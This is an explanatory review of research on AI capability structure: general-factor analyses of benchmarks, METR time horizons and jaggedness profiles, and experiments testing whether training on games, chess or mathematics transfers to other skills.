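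Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The curve seems to have made most of the difference, since the shares were nearly the same (41%, 37% and 14%) with the curve but without size. Whether one factor dominates can evidently depend on how researchers choose to scale the scores, which is a good reason not to read too much into any single percentage.

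### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since declined. On the five main tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from the year to March 2024, but only 77% among seven from the following six months. On a set of four tests, the share fell to 64% among models from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes the decline to AI companies starting to specialise after they had all relied on bigger networks and more data.

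This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 64% figure comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis, which did not confirm a second factor in any period with enough models to test. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. Correlations shrink when scores bunch near the top of a test, much as they do among highly ranked chess players.

Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs, where models gain one ability at the expense of another. When Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But this subtraction produces negative correlations even without trade-offs. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a high leftover score on one test means lower ones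 on others. If the leftover scores had equal variance on every test, the average correlation would be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. When Krakauer subtracted the effect of release date instead, all ten correlations were positive.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence of a trade-off. They analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark over the others they compared. The general factor rose reliably with model size, but most of the separate factors barely changed, apart from the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.

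Models that developers had tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the instruction-following factor but lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. The drop on MuSR was less consistent than the gain, and the models differed in other ways, so this does not prove that tuning caused the drop. Still, it suggests that training for one skill can sometimes damage another, which a positive correlation across all models would hide.

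The top of the leaderboard also changed when Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor instead of by average score. About 90% of the original top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. An exceptional average score is therefore decent evidence that a model is good in general, but poor evidence that it is exceptional.

### What the benchmarks leave out

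Most of these studies compare one kind of closed problem with another. Zhu is a partial exception, because four of its 12 benchmarks stand in for paid work, including GDPval, which uses tasks from a range of professions. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another and did not form a separate factor. This is fairly good evidence that models that do better on exams also do better on more practical tasks.

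Even so, a single factor did not capture all the differences between models. Zhu predicted each work benchmark from the other 11, using either one factor or three. Using three made a small improvement, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. But when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than one. A strong correlation also doesn't show that models do the work well, and the top models on Epoch AI's index still fell short in Hong's tests.

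Creative work also seems to have a general factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models across six creative domains, and that it remained after adjusting for the models' scores on a reasoning test. But that test consisted of analogies between strings of letters, which is a narrow measure of reasoning, so the creativity factor could still be mostly general capability.

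The biggest gap in the benchmark data is social skill. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists five groups of benchmarks behind Epoch AI's index (coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing), and none tests understanding of people. In humans, Bryan and Mayer found that the correlation between two reasoning tests dropped steeply when one was about people and the other about things. Epoch AI's drop in correlation from 0.79 to 0.68 looks much smaller, but its index has no social category in which a similar drop could appear.

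A few tests in the other studies come closer. In one that Burnell and colleagues included, models judge whether online comments are toxic, and it loaded at 0.83 on their reasoning factor. In another, models judge whether a film review is positive, and it loaded at 0.84 on comprehension but −0.33 on reasoning. Unlike social games, which these datasets don't include, neither test requires a model to work out what someone wants and act on it.

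Adding more tests would not solve the problem if all current models had the same weakness. The ADeLe Team (2026), which develops a rival method of evaluation, points out that factor analysis can find a skill only if models differ in it. If every model failed at calming an angry customer, or every model succeeded, the scores would not vary and no factor would appear, however important the skill was. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still have very uneven skills.

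The ADeLe Team's alternative is to define 18 capabilities in advance, rate how much of each a task demands, and compare those demands with what a given model can do. On kinds of task new to the method, it distinguished a model's successes from its failures with an accuracy measure of 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team considers this more informative than Epoch AI's index, whose scale can shift as new models and benchmarks are added. But someone still has to choose the 18 capabilities, and the method can miss any that are left out.

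### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds correspond to two interpretations of "general ability" in the one-factor equation. In a deep world, it is an ability inside the model, while in a contingent world it could be the developer's budget, since a company that can afford good training data for coding can usually afford it for mathematics and law as well.

The two explanations make different predictions about evidence other than ordinary benchmark scores:

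| Evidence | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of test that no developer trained for | Scores rise with general ability | Scores are unrelated to general ability |
| Extra training on one skill | Other skills improve too | Other skills stay the same |
| A developer that neglects a skill | Its models are about as good at the skill as at others | Its models fall behind on the skill |

Epoch AI contrasts AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, with the broad gains from early pretraining. It treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics until, presumably, the company worked on that too.

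AI companies also spend heavily on training data and practice tasks for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improving one skill reliably improved the rest. This evidence isn't decisive either, since a company in a hurry might train directly on accounting even if training on mathematics would eventually have improved its model's accounting.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a study close to the first test in the table. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts, but scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average.

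Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The low correlation may also reflect vision more than reasoning, because the models generally did worse on pictures than on text, whereas people found the picture puzzles easier. The tests are also not completely new to the models, because psychologists have used pattern puzzles of this kind since the 1930s and explanations of them are easy to find online. Epoch AI suspects a bias in the other direction as well, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. A collection of such benchmarks would make abilities look more separate than they are.

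Hardy and colleagues found that larger models did better across the board. This is hard to explain if skills are entirely contingent, because a developer can train a larger network on the same data without working on each skill separately. Tuning mostly affected particular skills. The most likely explanation is therefore that scale improves many skills together and later training adds to some of them individually. But a large model's training data already contain examples of mathematics, code and conversation, so scale may only be helping it learn more from each. These correlations cannot show whether a larger model would also be better at a skill that its training data left out.

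## How uneven models are when measured against people

A strong general factor across language models is compatible with large gaps between their skills and people's, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models. If every model lost 30 points on a negotiation test, the correlations would stay the same, but the models would be much worse at negotiating compared with people.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) offers an explanation for why models can share a general factor of ability and still look uneven next to people. Human brains are similar to one another, and so are language models, so each group has its own common scale of ability, but the two scales match poorly. Lewis expects that a general factor would look weaker if people took AI benchmarks or models took IQ tests, which psychologists design to avoid specialised knowledge. Lewis also points out that "uneven"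 depends on who is comparing, since a bat would find people excellent at seeing and very poor at echolocation.

Researchers have proposed two main ways of measuring the gaps. Time horizons are based on how long people need for a task, while jaggedness profiles are based on the spread of people's scores.

### How a time horizon works

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and take an average of the times of those who succeed. They then run each model on the same tasks several times and fit a logistic curve:

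P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.8 on METR's software tasks, where β averages about 0.6.

The table shows what different slopes would mean for a model with a two-hour horizon.

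| Time a person needs | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 68% | 56% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 44% | 48% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 32% | 44% |

With a slope of 0.6, the two-hour horizon is informative because the model is fairly reliable on short tasks, reaching 80% success at about 24 minutes, and usually fails on very long ones. With a slope of 0.08, task length hardly affects success, so the horizon describes almost nothing about what the model can do.

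A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds about half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can work, since models usually finish much faster than people. The success rate is also an average, so a model's chance on a particular task of that length may be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Models can therefore be very uneven even within software, on tasks that take people about the same time.

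### Horizons in different domains

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks to see whether software was typical. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives these results for the best models of the time:

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
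| Visual computer use, such as clicking through websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Time horizons grew fastest in mathematics, doubling about every 3 months on a set of competition problems. Neither the domains with long horizons nor computer use includes open-ended work. A program can check, for example, whether a model has booked the right flight. Models therefore had a large gap between skills even when both were easy to score, whereas a person who can debug software for an hour and a half can also use a web browser for more than two minutes.

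Part of the gap may have come from clumsy tools rather than poor reasoning. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubted that this could explain the equally poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena.

The individual figures are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no records of how long people took, so METR estimated the times. METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on one set of mathematics problems. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR could not estimate the slope and assumed it was 0.6, as in software. METR excluded any benchmark where most models had a slope below 0.25. This ruled out the video questions, because those about longer videos were barely harder than those about short ones.

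### How long a lagging domain takes to catch up

Because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, a gap between two domains can be expressed as a delay. If the horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than the one for software, it must double log₂ 50, or about 5.6, times to reach software's current horizon. At four months per doubling, that takes about 23 months, which is consistent with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

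By then software will have moved on. If both domains double every four months, the gap stays at 50-fold and the delay stays at 23 months. If their doubling times differ, the gap after T months is:

gap = 50 × 2^(T/a − T/b)

where a is the doubling time of the leading domain and b that of the lagging one. If a is 4 months and b is 6, the 50-fold gap doubles to 100-fold after a year. With a doubling time of 20 months, like the one METR found for driving, the lagging domain would need more than nine years to reach the leader's present level, and the gap would have grown enormously in the meantime.

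METR's 2025 figures are out of date for today's models. METR estimated the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still advancing quickly, but that their progress was getting harder to measure. In mathematics, models now prove conjectures that no person had proved, so there is no human time to compare them with. For computer use and driving, we can only extrapolate. If the computer-use horizon was about 2 minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it passed an hour in November 2026, while the driving horizon would have doubled only once. On its methods page, last updated in May 2026, METR still expected horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders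 of magnitude.

### A flatter picture from ordinary jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found much less unevenness across everyday office tasks. In the study, 41 language models attempted more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations, and people with experience in each job judged whether a manager would accept the results without edits. The models' work was acceptable at a minimally sufficient standard 60% of the time. The average for each field ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks were the written parts of the job.

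Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Each tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, far below the slope of 0.25 that METR requires. In about half of the job families, length had no significant relationship with success. A horizon calculated from such a flat curve is very sensitive to small errors. An error of about 2.5 percentage points in the average success rate would change the horizon by around 12% on METR's usual slope, but would more than double or halve it on this one.

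This is good evidence that models do not have 50-fold gaps everywhere. However, Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would save people at least 10% of their time, which excluded much of the work that models are worst at. Writing an answer to a personnel problem is also much easier than dealing with the people involved. METR's benchmarks have a similar limitation, since hardly any of them test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

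### Jaggedness profiles

Time horizons require tasks that get harder as they get longer. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that does not require such tasks. The first step is to choose what to compare: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the tasks people actually use AI for. The next step is to convert the model's scores to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations above or below the human average each score is.

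Some of these scores could be enormous, because a model can be far better than any person at a task on which people hardly differ. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest a limit, such as 3 in either direction, which a model reaches when it does better than about 99.9% of the comparison group. The resulting list of scores is the jaggedness profile. Their jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the scores in the profile:

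J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

where z̄ is the model's mean z-score. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them. They also track the change in J from one model to the next.

Morris and colleagues illustrate how J is calculated with a two-task example. Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, so J was 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, J fell to 0.91, mostly because the model did much better on the puzzles. Two tests are too few to show that Gemini was becoming more even in general.

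The limit on z-scores makes J harder to interpret for models that are superhuman at something. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the scores. Once the mathematics score reaches 3, any improvement on the puzzles lowers J, however much the model's mathematics has also improved. A falling J could therefore mean that a model's weaknesses are disappearing, but it can't show that its strengths have stopped growing. Comparing Gemini's mathematics with the general public's instead of experts' would probably also raise J.

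*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has a similar ceiling. It divides human cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a model gets full marks for matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, so even proving the Riemann Hypothesis would not have raised its score. It got 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so these scores don't describe its current models. But they show why an average is a poor guide to what a model can do in a job, since an employee who couldn't remember last week would struggle in most jobs, however good they were at mathematics.

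### Whether a unit means the same everywhere

These measures of gaps are only useful if their units are consistent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this for METR's software tasks, using 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, and their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures.

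The relationship was close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks were all about equally hard for the models. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use had a flat stretch in the same place, a domain starting at 2 minutes would cover nearly four of its 5.6 doublings unusually quickly, and the 23-month estimate would be too long. Nobody knows whether it has one, and tasks longer than today's may not follow the straight line.

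Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth rate holds up well in other checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The longest time horizons are the least certain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

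Lewis makes a more general objection, which better data would not remove. He argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating at any point on the thermometer. If one person gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

Even though time horizons are measured in minutes, which are real units, their exponential growth may reflect a steady rise in ability. Lewis notes that the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An adult can answer a times-table question in a second but might take weeks to answer a question from a doctoral exam. On METR's tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of raw score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so the same progress can appear as a straight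 line in raw score and an exponential curve in horizon.

Treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained in that one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, while the failure rate takes between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Both figures describe the same improvement, although the first makes it seem much faster.

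The objection applies to jaggedness profiles too. A z-score measures a model's lead or shortfall relative to how much people differ, and people differ much more at some things than at others. Almost every adult can follow a simple conversation, so a model slightly worse at it might be several standard deviations below average. A model could make an equally serious mistake in calculus and still be near the human average. J adds these scores as if a standard deviation were the same amount of ability in every domain.

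The findings that hold up are mostly about order. If a model beats most experts on one test and loses to most ordinary people on another, no change of units will reverse either result. Very large gaps also hold up better than small ones. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers did some tasks from their daily work about ten times faster than the outside professionals METR had hired, who didn't know the code. A tenfold error in the human times for one domain could turn a 50-fold gap into a 5-fold one, but it would not put computer use ahead of software.

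Delays in calendar time are more robust than the gaps they come from because they don't depend on the choice of scale. If computer use reaches a two-hour horizon two years after software did, it is two years behind on any scale that preserves order, such as minutes or the logarithm of minutes. This still assumes that two hours of one kind of work is comparable to two hours of the other, which is easier to defend for coding and using a browser than for proving theorems and calming an angry customer.

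## Experiments that train models on games, chess or mathematics

Training experiments test transfer directly by comparing a trained model with an untrained copy on a task outside the training. The best ones also include a control, a second copy that received similar training without the ingredient being tested.

The control matters because almost any extra training can change a model's habits. The model may write out more of its reasoning, or put its final answer where the marking program can find it. Either habit can raise scores on many tests, so a model may do better at mathematics after playing tic-tac-toe even if it learned nothing about reasoning from the game.

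### Snake, rotated objects and the transfer ratio

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach two games to a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. In Snake, the model steers a snake towards apples on a 10-by-10 grid while avoiding a rival. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and decides whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Its accuracy at Rotation rose from 47.4%, about chance, to 71.9%. Its average score on three mathematics tests with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%.

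For mathematics and Rotation, the transfer ratio (untrained gain over trained gain) is 2.9 / 24.5, or 0.12. Other tests give very different ratios for the same model:

| Untrained task | Before | After | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 | 1.09 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 | 0.12 |
| University-level questions in six fields | 45.7 | 47.7 | 0.08 |
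| General visual tests | 72.4 | 72.2 | −0.01 |

A ratio above 1 means that the model improved more at counting blocks, which it never practised, than at Rotation, which it did. The model could probably already count blocks fairly well, and training reduced habits that had lowered its score. If the games had taught it a new skill, Rotation should have improved more. Supervised fine-tuning on Snake also raised block-counting scores by 17 points, but it lowered mathematics scores by 10 points and geometry scores by 13.

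The other controls, which also used Snake alone, are more encouraging. Reinforcement learning on Snake raised the average score on blocks, geometry and mathematics from 49.1% to 62.3%. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones, the average was only 49.4%. To improve, the model therefore had to learn something about playing well, not just get practice at answering questions about Snake.

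But the training prompts also contained hints written by another language model, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (the rows plus the columns between two squares). These hints made the answers longer. Without them, training on Snake raised mathematics scores by 0.3 points instead of 1.7, so most of this small gain may have come from hints that were effectively about mathematics.

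Answer formatting can also distort comparisons between models. Xie and colleagues report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a similar model trained on mathematics problems, by 28.7 points in geometry. But MM-Eureka did slightly better on one of the two geometry tests. On the other, it scored 3.8%, compared with 45.6% for the model it was trained from. The marking program probably rejected the format of MM-Eureka's answers.

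### Playing against itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, a trading game that one player wins. As with AlphaZero, the same network played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. The control was supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games won by a larger model. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics.

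| Model | Before | After self-play | After fine-tuning on games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4. One would expect this difference if the games were partly teaching habits that instruction training also teaches.

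The game results support the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that chose legal moves at random won 24.5%. In Pig, a dice game not used in training, the base model won 0.2% of games and a copy trained only on tic-tac-toe won 97.6%. Learning tic-tac-toe should help very little with a dice game, so the base model probably lost because the game rejected its answers. The instruction-tuned version of the model also won 97.6% at Pig. Across six games it averaged 57.6%, close to the 59.5% of the model trained on all three training games. At Simple Negotiation it won 46.2%, more than a copy that had specialised in that game (39.1%).

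Better formatting doesn't explain the whole gain, though. On two of the eight benchmarks, which cover science and general knowledge, Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the base model worked examples of how to answer, and the trained model still beat it by 9.5 and 11.3 points. Winning more games wasn't enough to produce the full gain either. Models trained against a fixed opponent went from winning none of their games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning benchmarks than models trained by self-play.

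Longer answers don't seem to explain the gain, but it does depend on the model continuing to write out its reasoning. One side may have a built-in advantage in a game, such as moving first, so the training method adjusts each result:

A = R − b

Here R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and b is a running average of recent results for that side of that game. If the first player averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the adjustment, answers stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters while scores rose.

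Liu, Yu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for shared reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model being trained worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems call for them. These results make it plausible that the games encouraged useful habits, but they don't show that those habits caused the higher scores.

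Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to encourage such habits directly. They used the same three games and Qwen3-4B-Base, but had GPT-4 mark the reasoning as well:

adjusted result = A × φ + 0.2ψ

φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the particular game to 1 for reasoning that would apply anywhere, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 depending on whether the reasoning deteriorates or develops over the game. GPT-4's opinion can outweigh the result. If φ is 0 and ψ is −1, even a win scores −0.2, and training makes that way of playing less likely.

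Scores on two sets of 30 competition problems rose from 10% to 20% and from 3.3% to 13.3%, a gain of three questions on each. A coding score rose by about 10 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, no control experiment kept GPT-4's grading but removed the games, so the improvement may come more from the kind of reasoning GPT-4 rated highly than from poker.

Feng and colleagues also reran *SPIRAL*. On one mathematics competition, their trained model scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas the original team had reported a rise from 42% to 62%. The original training took about 200 hours of processor time on faster chips, and the newer study's runs took about 30, so the rerun may have been too short. The 5-point drop could also be chance, since the competition has only 40 questions.

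### Chess as the training task

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. They tried rewarding only the correct move, and also rewarding every move according to a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning. The graded reward generally worked better, but all the models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles. Chess programs rated 1800, a good club player's rating, solve about two thirds.

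The models seem to have lacked basic knowledge of chess. Given a position and up to five moves, none ever produced the correct resulting position. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions were right 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their explanations more thorough but didn't raise their peak performance.

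Reinforcement learning has trouble in this situation because it needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model tries each puzzle eight times and training compares the attempts. If the model has a 0.1% chance of finding the right move on each attempt, all eight fail with probability 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. They then get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) got better results by supplying chess knowledge before reinforcement learning. Stockfish solved about 39,000 puzzles, and a Gemini model wrote explanations as though it were discovering the solutions itself. Fine-tuning on these explanations raised a 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct first moves from almost zero to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 48.1%. Fine-tuning on only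 8,000 explanations reached about 20%, so the 1,000 that Hwang's team used were probably too few.

Even so, the resulting model, C1, was poor at complete games. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), which introduced Queen, reports that C1 lost all 32 of its games against chess engines of varying strength. A puzzle has one clearly best move, whereas a game includes many quiet positions, and a single blunder can lose it. If skill at chess puzzles doesn't reliably carry over to complete games, it probably doesn't carry over to running a business either.

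General models also used to be weak at chess. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like an average human amateur. Some ranked below a player that chose legal moves at random, largely because they forfeited games by giving illegal or unreadable moves.

More recent models are much better. On the rating scale of the chess website Lichess, Bhaskar and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster, who would be expected to score about 95% against Gemini. These ratings are rough because each model played only 32 games, and GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the Claude Fable models may well be stronger. Still, general models appear to have become strong club players while remaining far below Stockfish. Chess skill also varies a lot between models that are good at other things.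 On the puzzles that Tang and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26%, although Sonnet was one of the best coding models of its time.

Liu, He and colleagues also tested what else chess training improves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on discussions of chess and on reasoning from games between language models, then used reinforcement learning with Stockfish as the judge. They compared this with reinforcement learning on mathematics:

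| Training | Logic puzzles | Code | Competition mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 85.2 |
| Chess fine-tuning | 30.4 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 82.8 |
| Chess fine-tuning, then chess reinforcement learning | 48.0 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 83.6 |
| Chess fine-tuning, then mathematics reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics reinforcement learning only | 28.0 | 25.2 | 21.3 | 85.5 |

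The full chess training produced a large gain on logic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, but made little difference to anything else. Three quarters of the logic gain remained when mathematics replaced chess in the reinforcement learning, but hardly any remained without the chess fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model worked more systematically and checked its answers at the end, both of which help with these puzzles. It may have learned these habits from the chess itself or from the long, careful style of the answers it was trained on. Fine-tuning a control model on equally long, careful answers about another subject, such as cooking, would help to separate the two explanations.

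### Mathematics as the training task

Mathematics is a more important case, because developers already use it heavily in training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, and the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

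| Tests | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, code and medicine (three tests) | 36.6 | 46.2 | 37.5 |
| Planning (one test) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and false claims (four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The two methods improved mathematics by similar amounts but affected other skills very differently. Reinforcement learning raised the coding score from 29.7% to 40.6% and barely changed the score for following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the coding score to 21.9% and the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 reasoning models released by other developers, although those models also differed in size and training data.

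They summarise the results with a transferability index, a version of the transfer ratio that uses percentage changes:

index = 100 × average percentage gain on other tests / average percentage gain on mathematics

This gives much more weight to tests on which the model started with a low score. The rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on the planning test counts as a gain of 511%, while a rise from 37.6% to 40.2% in medicine counts as 7%. The published index for reinforcement learning on science, code, medicine and planning is about 80, but it falls to about 15 without the planning test. A model fine-tuned on shorter solutions has an index of 742, mostly because the index divides by the model's gain in mathematics, which was very small.

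Some of the extreme scores may again be due to how the model formatted its answers. On a test of recognising false claims, which normally asks for a yes or no, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 36% to 2%. Random guessing should get about half right, so the model was probably not giving a plain yes or no. This would still annoy a user, but it doesn't mean the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

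Huan and colleagues also measured how much the two methods changed the model internally. They gave the model the same questions before and after training and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. They reduced the activations at each layer to two dimensions, averaged them across layers and measured how far the average had moved. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after supervised fine-tuning.

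Another measure compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to the next token:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the new model, q is its probability in the old one, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the old model gave two tokens 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the result is 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. Reinforcement learning produced much smaller shifts than fine-tuning. In mathematics, it mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning also changed many words unrelated to the task.

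These findings fit the idea that reinforcement learning does less damage because the model trains on its own writing instead of imitating someone else's. But the changes in activations don't explain the side effects very well. On the conversation, common-sense, instruction and false-claim tests, the average activation moved by almost the same amount after reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as after fine-tuning (38.2), yet the scores ended up 32 points apart. The direction of the change presumably matters more than its size.

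### New skills or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning may give a model a new skill, or it may only make the model use an existing skill more often. One way to tell is to give the original model many attempts. Suppose it solves a type of problem 5% of the time and training raises this to 60%. With 100 attempts at a problem, the original model would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so it could already find the solution before training.

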